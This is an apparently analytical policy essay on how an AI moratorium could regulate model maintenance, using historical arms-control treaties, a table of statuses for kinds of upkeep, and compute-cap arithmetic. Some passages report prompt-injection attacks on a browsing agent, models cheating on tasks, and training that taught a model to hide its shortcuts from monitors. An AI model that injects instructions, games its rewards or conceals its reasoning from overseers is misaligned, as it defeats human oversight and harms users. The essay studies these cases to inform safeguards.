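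This combination is stricter than a test of purpose alone, which the chemical and biological weapons treaties rely on more heavily. A navy could not justify a bigger main gun by claiming it was for defence against submarines. The tonnage limit applied to each ship, so a navy could not have gained a new allowance by splitting the work into several refits. But a flat limit is looser for smaller ships. It was about 9% of the USS *Maryland*'s displacement and 14% of the USS *Florida*'s. A flat compute allowance is likewise looser for smaller models. The 10²³ FLOP that Scher and colleagues would allow for post-training is 10% of the compute used to train a 10²⁴ FLOP model and 1% of that used to train a 10²⁵ FLOP model.

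The negotiators also made exceptions for particular countries. France and Italy could thicken their ships' armour and fit guns of up to 16 inches, within the same weight limit, and Britain could finish alterations it had already begun on the battlecruiser *Renown*.

Foreign observers could check some of this by looking at a ship in port. They could count its guns, see new bulges and estimate extra weight from how low it sat in the water, though thicker deck armour was harder to see. The treaty did not provide for inspections. A country had to report the dimensions and displacement of each replacement ship, but did not have to report them when it refitted an old one.

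The wording left room for improvements that had little to do with bombs or torpedoes. The refit rule did not mention engines or the instruments that aim the guns. Elsewhere the treaty required navies to remove those instruments from a ship due for scrapping, to make it unfit for war, so the negotiators knew they mattered. Replacing the instruments might have counted as reconstruction, a word the treaty did not define. In the 1920s Britain objected to American plans to let battleship guns tilt higher, which would increase their range without changing their calibre or number. American officials replied that the treaty did not forbid it.

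Developers can add some of the software around a model as a separate part, like a torpedo bulge on a warship. If a developer adds an input filter, an inspector can confirm that the model behind it has not changed. Safety retraining is harder to check because a model does not keep the weights for refusing requests separate from those for writing programs. The same update can affect both, and an inspector cannot tell from looking at the new weights whether the model's other abilities have stayed the same.

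The Washington Treaty used a looser rule for naval bases in the Pacific. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to strengthen certain bases, but could carry out "such repair and replacement of worn-out weapons and equipment as is customary" in peacetime. Navies knew from long experience what was customary, but AI developers have no comparable experience, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were still changing their practices from month to month.

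### SALT II and the five percent rule

SALT II, the arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1979, allowed both countries to modernise their missiles within its limits. But each could introduce only one new type of intercontinental ballistic missile, so the negotiators had to decide when a modified missile counted as new. The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) reports that the Carter administration first proposed banning all new types and the Soviet Union refused. Allowing each country one new type meant the United States could go ahead with its planned MX missile.

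Under the treaty text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, a missile was a new type if it differed from those flight-tested by 1 May 1979 in its number of stages, in whether its fuel was liquid or solid, or by more than 5% in length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. Throw-weight is the weight of what the missile delivers, including its warheads and the equipment that releases them. A country could reduce a missile's weight by more than 5% by removing warheads or fuel without making it a new type.

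These features were measurable but did not include accuracy, so either country could fit better guidance to an old missile without it counting as a new type. Ralph Earle, who helped negotiate the treaty, later called the restriction only "a gesture" toward the limits on quality that Washington had wanted. A rule based on the number of weights in a model would have the same weakness, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights' values but not their number.

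A percentage limit on increases in test scores would come closer to measuring capability, but the same percentage can represent very different improvements. If a model's score on a set of tasks rises by 5%, from 90 to 94.5 out of 100, the number of tasks it fails falls by almost half. If its score rises by 5% from 20 to 21, that number falls by only about 1%.

Each side checked the other's missiles by watching test flights and intercepting telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground. The treaty banned encrypting telemetry only when this impeded verification. American negotiators conceded that deciding when encryption impeded verification was a "judgment call".

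The Soviet Union began testing a missile known in the West as the SS-24 in 1982 and declared it as its one new type. In February 1983 it began testing another, the SS-25. *The SS–X–24 and SS–X–25* (Timbie, 1985), written for a senior State Department colleague, explains that the Soviet Union called the SS-25 a permitted modernisation of the SS-13, a 1960s missile. The United States disagreed because the two missiles differed in throw-weight, by 50% according to the US arms control agency. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords* reports that in 1985 the official Soviet news agency dismissed the American charges as imaginary. The chief of the Soviet army staff later argued that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one.

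A precise threshold could not settle this dispute, because the two governments disagreed about the measurements of both missiles. Even if the true difference was exactly 5%, the United States would have found 50% if it had underestimated the old missile's throw-weight by 16% and overestimated the new one's by 20% (1.05 × 1.20 ÷ 0.84 = 1.5). This does not show that the Soviet account was true, and the Soviet Union withheld the specifications that could have supported it. It also encrypted almost all of its missile telemetry, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, which sets out President Reagan's findings. Reagan ended American observance of SALT II, which the US Senate had never ratified, in May 1986, mainly because of what the directive calls a pattern of Soviet noncompliance. The United States still listed the SS-25 as a violation in 1993,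 according to *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005).

SALT II had a better way to set the baseline for the one new missile it allowed each side. The owner could adjust the design during early test flights. The missile's size and weight at the 25th launch, or at the last launch before deployment if that came sooner, then became the reference values. For missiles already in service, the baseline came from past flights that the two sides had measured separately. An AI moratorium would begin with models already in use, so an outside body would need to test them and record the results before developers started retraining.

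START I, the 1991 treaty that followed, changed the thresholds and how they were checked. According to an official analysis of its definitions, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, one way a missile could qualify as new was if its launch weight or length changed by at least 10%. An increase in throw-weight counted only if it was at least 21% and the length of the first stage also changed by at least 5%. START I also banned most encryption of telemetry, and if a country declared a new type because its launch weight had changed, the other country could have both the old and new missiles weighed.

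## Sorting maintenance by what it changes

Changes to the software and rules around a model are the easiest kind of maintenance to distinguish from improvement. Changes to the weights range from a short training run that teaches the model to refuse one type of request to training that affects nearly everything the model does.

A regulator could give each kind of work one of four default statuses. Developers could do "free" work without telling anyone. They would have to report "notify" work but could start it at once. They would need permission before starting "approve" work. "Barred" work would be illegal during the moratorium.

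### Changes outside the weights

Fixing a security hole in a server does not affect what the model can do, so this work should be unrestricted. Tightening limits on accounts should be unrestricted too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers account enforcement and trusted access, which means opening some uses only to customers the company has vetted. A company should report loosening such a limit, because doing so lets more people use a dangerous ability even though the model is the same.

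A classifier is a program, often a small language model, that estimates whether a conversation is harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. While the model writes, a "linear probe" computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside its layers. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model already produces those numbers. If the score is high, a second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

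In a month's trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on some 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the computing needed for inference by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The new system needs about 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation, so filters can get much better while the model behind them stays the same. Evading a filter can also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues made Claude Opus 4 disguise its answers in the ways that two known attacks require, its score on a hard science test fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other.

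Fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5 to score conversations would count as post-training under the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, even though the resulting model would do nothing else. A drafter could exempt classifiers that output only a score, since they cannot write a computer virus.

A system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. In April 2026 Anthropic told the model in its coding tool, Claude Code, to keep its final answers under 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of tests had found no harm, but broader tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction after four days, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A different instruction might improve performance as much as this one reduced it, so developers should report changes to the prompt, but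 these changes are too small and frequent to justify delaying them.

Anthropic also fixed a bug that made Claude Code discard the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. The fix improved performance but only restored what users had before. If a regulator had recorded the capability baseline while the bug was active, the repair would have looked like a forbidden gain.

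### Narrow changes to the weights

Refusal training often makes a model less useful. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training models to reason made them less safe, and that subsequent safety training restored their safety but made them reason less well. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek's R1. The version with 7 billion weights averaged 65.5 out of 100 on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Each of five existing safety training methods lowered that average to between 60 and 63.5. In a separate comparison, one of those methods raised the share of harmless requests that a model refused from 4.7% to 35%.

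Sun and colleagues propose a way to avoid the loss. At each step, their program works out the direction s in which to move the weights to improve safety, and the direction r that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, so that s·r is negative, the program removes the conflicting part:

corrected s = s − (s·r ÷ r·r) × r

In a model with only two weights, if s is (3, −1) and r is (0, 1), the corrected step is (3, 0). If the step is small enough, the safety update leaves reasoning unchanged.

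The program also takes a step along r by training on mathematics and coding problems in the same run, which raised the smallest model's average from 45.9 to 47.4. Its developers had a real safety purpose but produced a slightly more capable model. The 7-billion-weight model scored 92.8 on a set of 500 mathematics problems before safety training. It scored 93.1 after the full method, and 90.6 when Sun and colleagues left out the mathematics and coding data. A moratorium could accept the small loss from leaving out such data, and require approval for any refusal training that includes practice in other skills.

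A developer can also limit an update by training far fewer numbers. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a large table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, so that the new weights are W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A with a width of 8 contain about 66,000, or 0.4% as many. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that LoRA taught refusals as effectively as retraining the whole model and kept reasoning close to its original level. But a developer could also use an update this small to teach a new skill.

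Adversarial training uses successful attacks as training examples. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that browses the web and may read instructions that an attacker has hidden in a page or an email. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write such attacks. This model tests an attack on a simulated agent and revises it several times based on the agent's reasoning and actions. In one attack, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the real agent to ignore such attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users.

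The repaired agent mainly gets better at resisting attacks. The attacker, which OpenAI built from a frontier model, learned to steer agents through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. A regulator who examined only the released agent would miss the more dangerous model, so training an attacker should require approval even where training the defender requires only a report.

Unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more contagious. A simple method reverses the usual training update on hazardous text, so the model gets worse at predicting it, and trains normally on other text to preserve the model's other knowledge. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports a newer method that brings scores on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions close to chance and preserves general knowledge better than aggressive methods.

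These scores can make unlearning look more thorough than it is. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) applied its own unlearning method to a model and then fine-tuned it further. After 400 ordinary examples, attacks succeeded about 40% of the time. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) suggests that unlearning trains some neurons to suppress the knowledge, which stays in the model. Later training can then disturb the suppression, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that harmless data is enough to do this.

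*Position* (2026) argues that a model has unlearned something only if it matches a model trained without that data, including the loss of any useful abilities the data provided. The sure way to get such a model is to retrain from scratch, which a moratorium would forbid for a frontier model. Regulators should therefore treat unlearning as suppression and test for the hazardous knowledge again after every fine-tuning run.

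Unlearning also has side effects that developers may not notice. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) found that models lost harmless knowledge, some of it on unrelated topics, and that standard benchmarks did not detect the loss. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that one family of unlearning methods can also bring out new behaviours and capabilities.

### Broad changes to the weights

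A knowledge update continues pre-training on recent text to teach the model about recent developments, such as a new version of a programming language. The same text may contain new mathematics and descriptions of better AI methods, and the developer cannot limit what the model learns to names and dates. A search tool provides much of the benefit without training. The moratorium should therefore bar general updates but let developers seek approval to correct dangerous errors, such as an outdated drug dose.

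Reinforcement learning for honesty is harder to refuse. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for hazards, found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks. But a more honest model can also look more capable. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) puts Argon, a Google model released before Neon, 23 points above Google's previous non-Flash model on a capability index, and attributes the gains partly to fewer hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). If an index deducts points for false answers, a model can score higher just by saying it doesn't know instead of guessing.

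What the grader rewards is a better guide to what a training run changes than the run's label. Rewarding a coding agent for admitting that its program failed the tests trains honesty, and a regulator could approve that run. If the agent is instead rewarded for passing the tests, the run trains skill, and the regulator should bar it even if the developer calls it a reliability repair.

Retraining can also hide a fault. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's safety report about a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During training, the model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those signs, unmentioned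 shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). A developer who tracked only the open discussion would have thought the model was cheating less. In a comparable run without the pressure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure taught it to stop mentioning them.

A penalty meant for another purpose can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used a common penalty that keeps a model close to its starting version, and the model learned to cheat while its written reasoning claimed to be solving the problem. Developers have a motive to take the risk, since OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that light pressure on the reasoning made agents more capable and more aligned. A regulator who approves an honesty training run should therefore require tests of the model's behavior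 and not accept cleaner reasoning as proof of a repair.

Broad training can weaken a model's safeguards even when it doesn't target refusals. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* cites evidence that models became substantially less safe after learning to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a similar loss of safety from fine-tuning on written reasoning. An approved update to a model's knowledge could therefore make new refusal training necessary.

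### Upkeep that extends what users can do

Quantisation stores each weight less precisely. At 16 bits per weight, the imaginary model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes and needs three H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At 4 bits it takes up 50 gigabytes and fits on one. The model usually gets slightly worse, but the same hardware can run more copies of it. Quantisation involves no training, so a rule that covers only training would not apply to it. It can still undo a safety repair, and *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) lists it among the ways that unlearned knowledge resurfaces. One likely reason is that unlearning changes many weights only slightly, and rounding can cancel the change. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, for example, both values round to 0.3.

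Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger one. A company might present this as a cheaper way to run an existing service. Distillation doesn't improve the most capable model, but it does improve the student, which far more people can afford to run. The 7-billion-weight model that Sun and colleagues used is one such student, and it solved 57% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Developers should need approval to distil into a small model. They should not be allowed to distil into a frontier model, because they could combine the skills of several specialised models in one that is better than any of them.

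Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it answers. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium to reduce delays. Users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and in April the company restored the high setting for most models and set a higher one for its newest model. A moratorium could allow any setting up to the highest the developer offered when the halt began, and require approval for anything higher.

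New tools and scaffolds can add even more capability. OpenAI's simulator, for example, let the attacker model test and revise an attack before committing to it, without any change to the model's weights. But customers can write their own scaffolds, so a long approval process for the developer's would achieve little. For most of the developer's scaffolds, a report should be enough, but those that automate AI research should require approval.

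### Why repairs outside the weights should come first

If a filter or a new instruction would work about as well as retraining, a developer should have to use it first. It adds no capability to the model itself, and the developer can remove it if it causes trouble. An inspector can also confirm that the weights haven't changed by comparing a digital fingerprint of the file with an earlier one.

The disadvantage is that the model keeps its fault. An agent that tends to attack other computers will still do so whenever the filter fails to recognise the attack. These repairs are also useless once the weights are public or stolen, because anyone who runs a copy can leave out the filter. Retraining before release offers some protection, but the experiments on unlearning show that a little fine-tuning can undo it. The preference therefore suits models that a company keeps on its own servers. Even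 then, a developer should be able to seek approval for retraining when a serious fault remains in the filtered model.

The statuses below would apply alongside any limits on compute or measured capability.

| Work | Do the weights change? | Likely effect on capability | Default status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server security fixes, tighter account limits | No | None | Free |
| Looser account limits | No | None, but more people can use the model's abilities | Notify |
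| Input and output classifiers | Only in the classifier | None in the model; some false refusals | Notify |
| System prompts | No | Usually small, up or down | Notify |
| Refusal training, adversarial training of the released model | Yes | Often a small loss; a gain if the run includes other skills | Notify; approve if it includes other skills |
| Training an attacker model | Yes, in the attacker | Large gain in attack skill | Approve |
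| Unlearning | Yes | Loss of hazardous and some harmless knowledge, often reversible | Notify |
| Knowledge updates | Yes | Hard to predict, possibly large | Barred; approve for dangerous errors |
| Reinforcement learning for honesty | Yes | Can raise test scores or hide faults | Approve |
| Reinforcement learning for success at tasks | Yes | Gain | Barred |
| Quantisation | Yes, by rounding | Slight loss, but cheaper to run | Notify |
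| Distillation | Yes, in the student | Large gain in the student | Approve; barred for frontier models |
| Reasoning budgets | No | Gain | Free up to the old maximum; approve above it |
| New tools and scaffolds | No | Gain, sometimes large | Notify; approve if they automate AI research |

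## Limiting retraining by compute

Before a retraining run starts, a regulator can work out how much compute it will use, without having to judge the developer's motives. But since 2025 researchers have achieved large gains in reasoning with runs no bigger than an ordinary safety repair, so a compute cap can stop only the improvements that need larger runs.

### Counting the operations

Training takes about six operations per weight per token, and generating text takes about two. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, the count includes only those weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token, so counting all its weights would give a total about 18 times too high.

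Reinforcement learning needs both steps, which makes about eight operations per active weight for each token generated. The 100-million-token repair to the imaginary model, which could be refusal training, took 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If all 100 billion of the model's weights are active, reinforcement learning on 10 billion generated tokens would take:

8 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁰ = 8 × 10²¹ FLOP

If the reinforcement learning consisted of a million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, it would take over a hundred times as much compute as the refusal training. It would still stay below the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring begins in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, and far below the 10²³ FLOP at which the draft bans post-training.

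It wouldn't need a large data centre either. An H100 chip rarely reaches its rated speed in practice. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the rating, sixteen of them would finish in two weeks:

8 × 10²¹ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 million seconds, or 14.5 days

The largest cluster that the draft would leave unmonitored is sixteen H100s. Memory is a further obstacle to retraining on such a cluster. The sixteen chips hold 1,280 gigabytes, and the draft also requires monitoring of any cluster with more memory than that, but the usual way of training every weight in a model this size needs about 1,600 gigabytes. A developer could avoid the memory limit by using LoRA, which needs less.

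Small choices about what to count can push a run over a line. If a second model of the same size grades every attempt, reading the attempts adds two more operations per weight per token and brings the total to exactly 10²² FLOP. Measurement error matters too. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, lets a developer calculate operations from the model's design, as above, or from its hardware:

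FLOP = number of chips × seconds × rated speed × share of that speed achieved

The guidelines accept an estimate with an error margin of 30%. A developer that reported 8 × 10²¹ FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10²² FLOP. A moratorium's limit should apply to the top of the range.

### Adding small runs together

The draft treaty's ban applies to each run separately. A developer could repeat the reinforcement learning run thirteen times on the same model, with new tasks each time, and use 1.04 × 10²³ FLOP in total without any single run reaching even the monitoring threshold. The developer loses little by splitting the work, because each run can start from the weights the last one produced.

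A compute ledger would close this gap. It is a running total of all the computing used to change one model and its descendants, and the regulator would compare that total with the limits. If the ledger started at zero when the moratorium began, the second run would trigger monitoring and the thirteenth would be illegal.

California already adds up compute this way. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It also includes integer operations, so developers can't lower the count by training with whole numbers. But California uses the total to decide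 which models bring legal duties for their developers, and training can continue past 10²⁶. A ledger can add up compute the same way but should count only compute used from the start date, so that large models don't begin over the limit.

The ledger also has to track copies of the model. A developer could make thirteen copies and train each on a different skill, using only 8 × 10²¹ FLOP per copy. The developer could then combine the copies by averaging their weights, and the result may have several of the skills. The European Commission requires developers to count the compute used to produce every set of weights they combine. Under the same rule, merging all thirteen copies would count as 1.04 × 10²³ FLOP and break the ban.

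### How much a small run can add

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 questions with written reasoning and answers. The training took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s and used at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a four-hundredth of the monitoring line. The model solved 8 of 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, before the training and 15 after it.

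It solved 17 with a technique called budget forcing. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software blocks the end-of-reasoning marker and adds the word "Wait", and the model often then finds its own mistake. This takes no training, so a cap on retraining wouldn't apply. The gains levelled off after about six extensions, and blocking the marker too often can send the model into loops.

The AIME has only 30 problems, but scores also rose on 198 graduate-level science questions, from 49% to 60% with budget forcing, and on 500 competition mathematics problems, from 84% to 93%. Muennighoff and colleagues chose their 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on 1,000 examples chosen more simply, such as at random, gave much worse AIME scores, while training on the whole pool was not substantially better. The choice of examples therefore mattered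 more than their number, and a FLOP count doesn't measure how well the examples were chosen.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a longer work that includes the s1 experiments, concludes that the ability to reason was already latent in the pre-trained weights, which would mean that fine-tuning mostly brought it out. The base model had not had this kind of reasoning training. Leading models in 2026 have, so the same 1,000 examples would probably add much less to them. But these models may have other latent abilities that fine-tuning with little compute could bring out, so the result is still a warning.

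A limit on how many weights a developer may change would not help. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained a model with 7.6 billion weights by adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each large table of weights W like this:

new W = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from decomposing W into its main directions, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training changes only v, a small set of numbers that many of the model's matrices can share.

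Reinforcement learning on simple mathematics word problems raised the model's score from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers raised it to only 83%. In a second set of experiments, with harder problems, the average over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1, about two-thirds of the gain from training every weight. However, in that second set the model scored 88% on the simple problems before any of this training, so part of the first gain may come from learning the expected answer format. Morris and colleagues also suggest that Qwen models' pre-training data may have included similar problems. Llama models needed more trained numbers to do as well.

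Training only 13 numbers does not take much less compute than training all of a model's weights, because the model still has to generate every attempt and the program still has to trace each error back through the layers. Based on the number and maximum length of the attempts, I estimate that the first experiment took at most about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Compute is a sounder basis for a rule than the number of weights changed, because it would treat this experiment like any other run of that size.

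DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a much larger run. The company made a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pre-trained DeepSeek-V3, with no examples of reasoning to copy. Simple programs checked the final answers and their format. At each of 10,400 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

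To turn these numbers into FLOP, one needs the average length of an attempt. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* infers about 4,000 tokens from DeepSeek's graphs, which gives:

5.3 million × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²¹ FLOP

Attempts became longer late in the run, so the true total may be nearer 10²² FLOP. That is about a tenth of the threshold for the post-training ban and 0.3% of the compute used to pre-train V3.

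Epoch AI's own estimate was 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which would have put the run at six times the ban's threshold. The estimate was too high because DeepSeek had not yet disclosed how many attempts it made at each step, and Epoch AI assumed 65,536 when the actual number was 512. A regulator would need the developer's training records to count the compute accurately.

A treaty would also need to specify how to count compute. The supplement to the published paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), puts R1-Zero at 101,000 hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. At the H100's rated speed, those hours would equal 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The gap between that figure and the run's operation count suggests that the chips achieved only about 3% of the rated speed, which is possible because generating text one token at a time leaves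 much of a chip idle. A treaty that counted chip-hours at full speed would ban a run that a count of operations would allow. The limit should apply to operations, with chip-hours used to check whether the reported number is possible.

All the work on R1 and R1-Zero took about 5.5% as much chip time as V3's pre-training. That ratio is a poor guide to the leading models of 2026 because developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning. They do not usually publish enough detail for outsiders to calculate the current ratio.

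### Why inefficient training can still be powerful

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a reason to think that a cap on reinforcement learning might be tight. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he compares how much a model can learn from the same amount of computing in each stage of training. In pre-training, every token tells the model something, about 3 bits for most of the run. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grader, the model finds out only whether the whole attempt worked. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries this much information:

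−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

This is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0.08 bits when p is 99%. Spread over an attempt of 10,000 tokens, 1 bit is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pre-training. Ord estimates the overall disadvantage at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, with the largest disadvantage for agents that work on long tasks.

Ord adds that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a grader can give partial credit. Knowing whether a solution worked is also nearly always worth far more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web page. He guesses that reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks they practise without giving them the broad gains of pre-training.

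R1-Zero shows that a little information can greatly improve a model. Its 5.3 million pass-or-fail results carried at most 5.3 million bits about which answers were right, less than 700 kilobytes. A possible explanation, from Morris and colleagues, is that a model that copies examples has to absorb all their details, including irrelevant ones, whereas a reward indicates which features lead to success. If pre-training has already supplied most of the ability, a small amount of the right information may be enough.

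Ord's argument implies that a cap would most restrict training agents for long projects, which is probably the most important training to restrict under a moratorium. With 10²³ FLOP, the imaginary model could write and learn from 125 billion tokens, enough for 12.5 million attempts at a 10,000-token mathematics problem but only 125,000 attempts at a million-token software project. The cap would equally restrict training to repair faults that appear only during long tasks, such as attacks on unrelated computers.

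The effect also varies by subject. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used results from about 7,000 models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of pre-training compute. Models without post-training came close to that score on a test of broad knowledge but fell far below it on hard mathematics and on following instructions. Over successive periods, the score stayed roughly stable on four of six tests but kept rising in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues did not sort models by post-training compute, so a drafter cannot use their results to work out which cap would have prevented the rise. The results do suggest that the same allowance could yield more mathematical skill each year while adding little knowledge.

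### Fixed and relative caps

A cap can also be set as a share of the original model's training compute. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of that compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most powerful models, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for the rest, according to the law firm Freshfields.

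A third of the original training compute is far too high a limit for a moratorium. The imaginary model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the limit would be 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is twenty times the threshold for the ban in the treaty draft and enough for 250 of the reinforcement learning runs. The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes clear that the threshold of a third is meant to be high, so that most companies that fine-tune a model do not take on a provider's duties.

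The EU rule also leaves out the developers that matter most to a moratorium. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the threshold applies only to downstream companies, and that any later work by the original provider counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. A moratorium that copied this wording would limit a hospital that adapted a model but not the company that built it.

A lower percentage would fix the size of the allowance, but relative caps have another weakness. For ordinary fine-tuning, both sides of the limit include the number of weights, which cancels out:

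6 × weights × new tokens ≤ share × 6 × weights × original tokens

new tokens ≤ share × original tokens

A 1% cap would allow the imaginary model 100 billion new tokens. A model ten times larger, trained on the same text, would get the same number of tokens but could use ten times the FLOP. A fixed FLOP cap would allow the larger model only a tenth as many tokens as the smaller one, so it would most restrict the models that are usually more capable. It would also make the larger model harder to repair, since a single reinforcement learning run on 10 billion tokens would use 8 × 10²² FLOP.

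A model's original training compute is not a reliable measure of its capability. Epoch AI notes that Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and does significantly worse on benchmarks. A cap relative to original compute would give the weaker model about twice the allowance. A fixed cap is therefore better, with an exception for a large model when a serious repair would exceed the cap.

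### Synthetic data, discarded attempts and teachers

Developers often train models on text generated by another model. The EU guidelines count the compute used to generate such data, including samples the developer discards, unless the data is public. Counting discarded samples raises the total substantially when a developer keeps only a small share of what it generates. Suppose the imaginary model generates 10 billion tokens and trains on the best tenth. Generation takes 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and training takes 6 × 10²⁰, for a total of 2.6 × 10²¹. If the discarded samples didn't count, the total would be 8 × 10²⁰, less than a third as much. A moratorium should count discarded samples because selecting the best ones is part of what improves the model.

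The exception for public data makes sense for a company that collects text from the web and can't tell which of it a model wrote. But a developer could publish its own synthetic data and then train on it without counting the compute used to generate it. A moratorium should require developers to count the compute used for any data they generated themselves, whether or not they published it.

It is harder to decide whether to count the compute used in failed experiments. The guidelines exclude these experiments if their only benefit was what the researchers learned. Under that rule, a developer in a moratorium could train twenty versions of a model, delete nineteen and record the compute for one. Scher and colleagues' definition of a training run would cover this because it includes large searches over training settings. But if every abandoned run stayed on the ledger, a developer that found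 a fault halfway through would have a reason to keep the faulty weights instead of returning to an earlier copy. The regulator could remove a run from the ledger when the developer reports a safety fault, deletes the resulting weights and does not use the data elsewhere.

The guidelines also exclude evaluations and red-teaming from the compute count. A moratorium should keep that exclusion. Otherwise, developers would have to divide a limited compute allowance between testing a model and repairing it.

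The s1 model was trained on reasoning generated by a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and scored 56.7% on the AIME, close to this teacher's 60%. Only about 54% of the teacher's written solutions were correct, so the student seems to have learned how to work through problems more than the answers themselves. The EU guidelines would not count the compute used to train the teacher. Counting it would put almost any student of a frontier model over the limit, which would effectively ban distillation. It would also rule out refusal training whenever a frontier model had written the examples. The ledger should therefore count the compute used to generate the examples, and the approval process should decide whether a developer may distil at all.

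### Where to set the cap

The s1 run used less compute than the refusal training in the worked example, partly because its model was smaller. Even on a model with 100 billion weights, it would have taken at most about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about the same as the refusal training.

| Run | Compute in FLOP | Share of the 10²² monitoring line | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 13 numbers | At most 2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.2% | Word problems, 76% to 91% |
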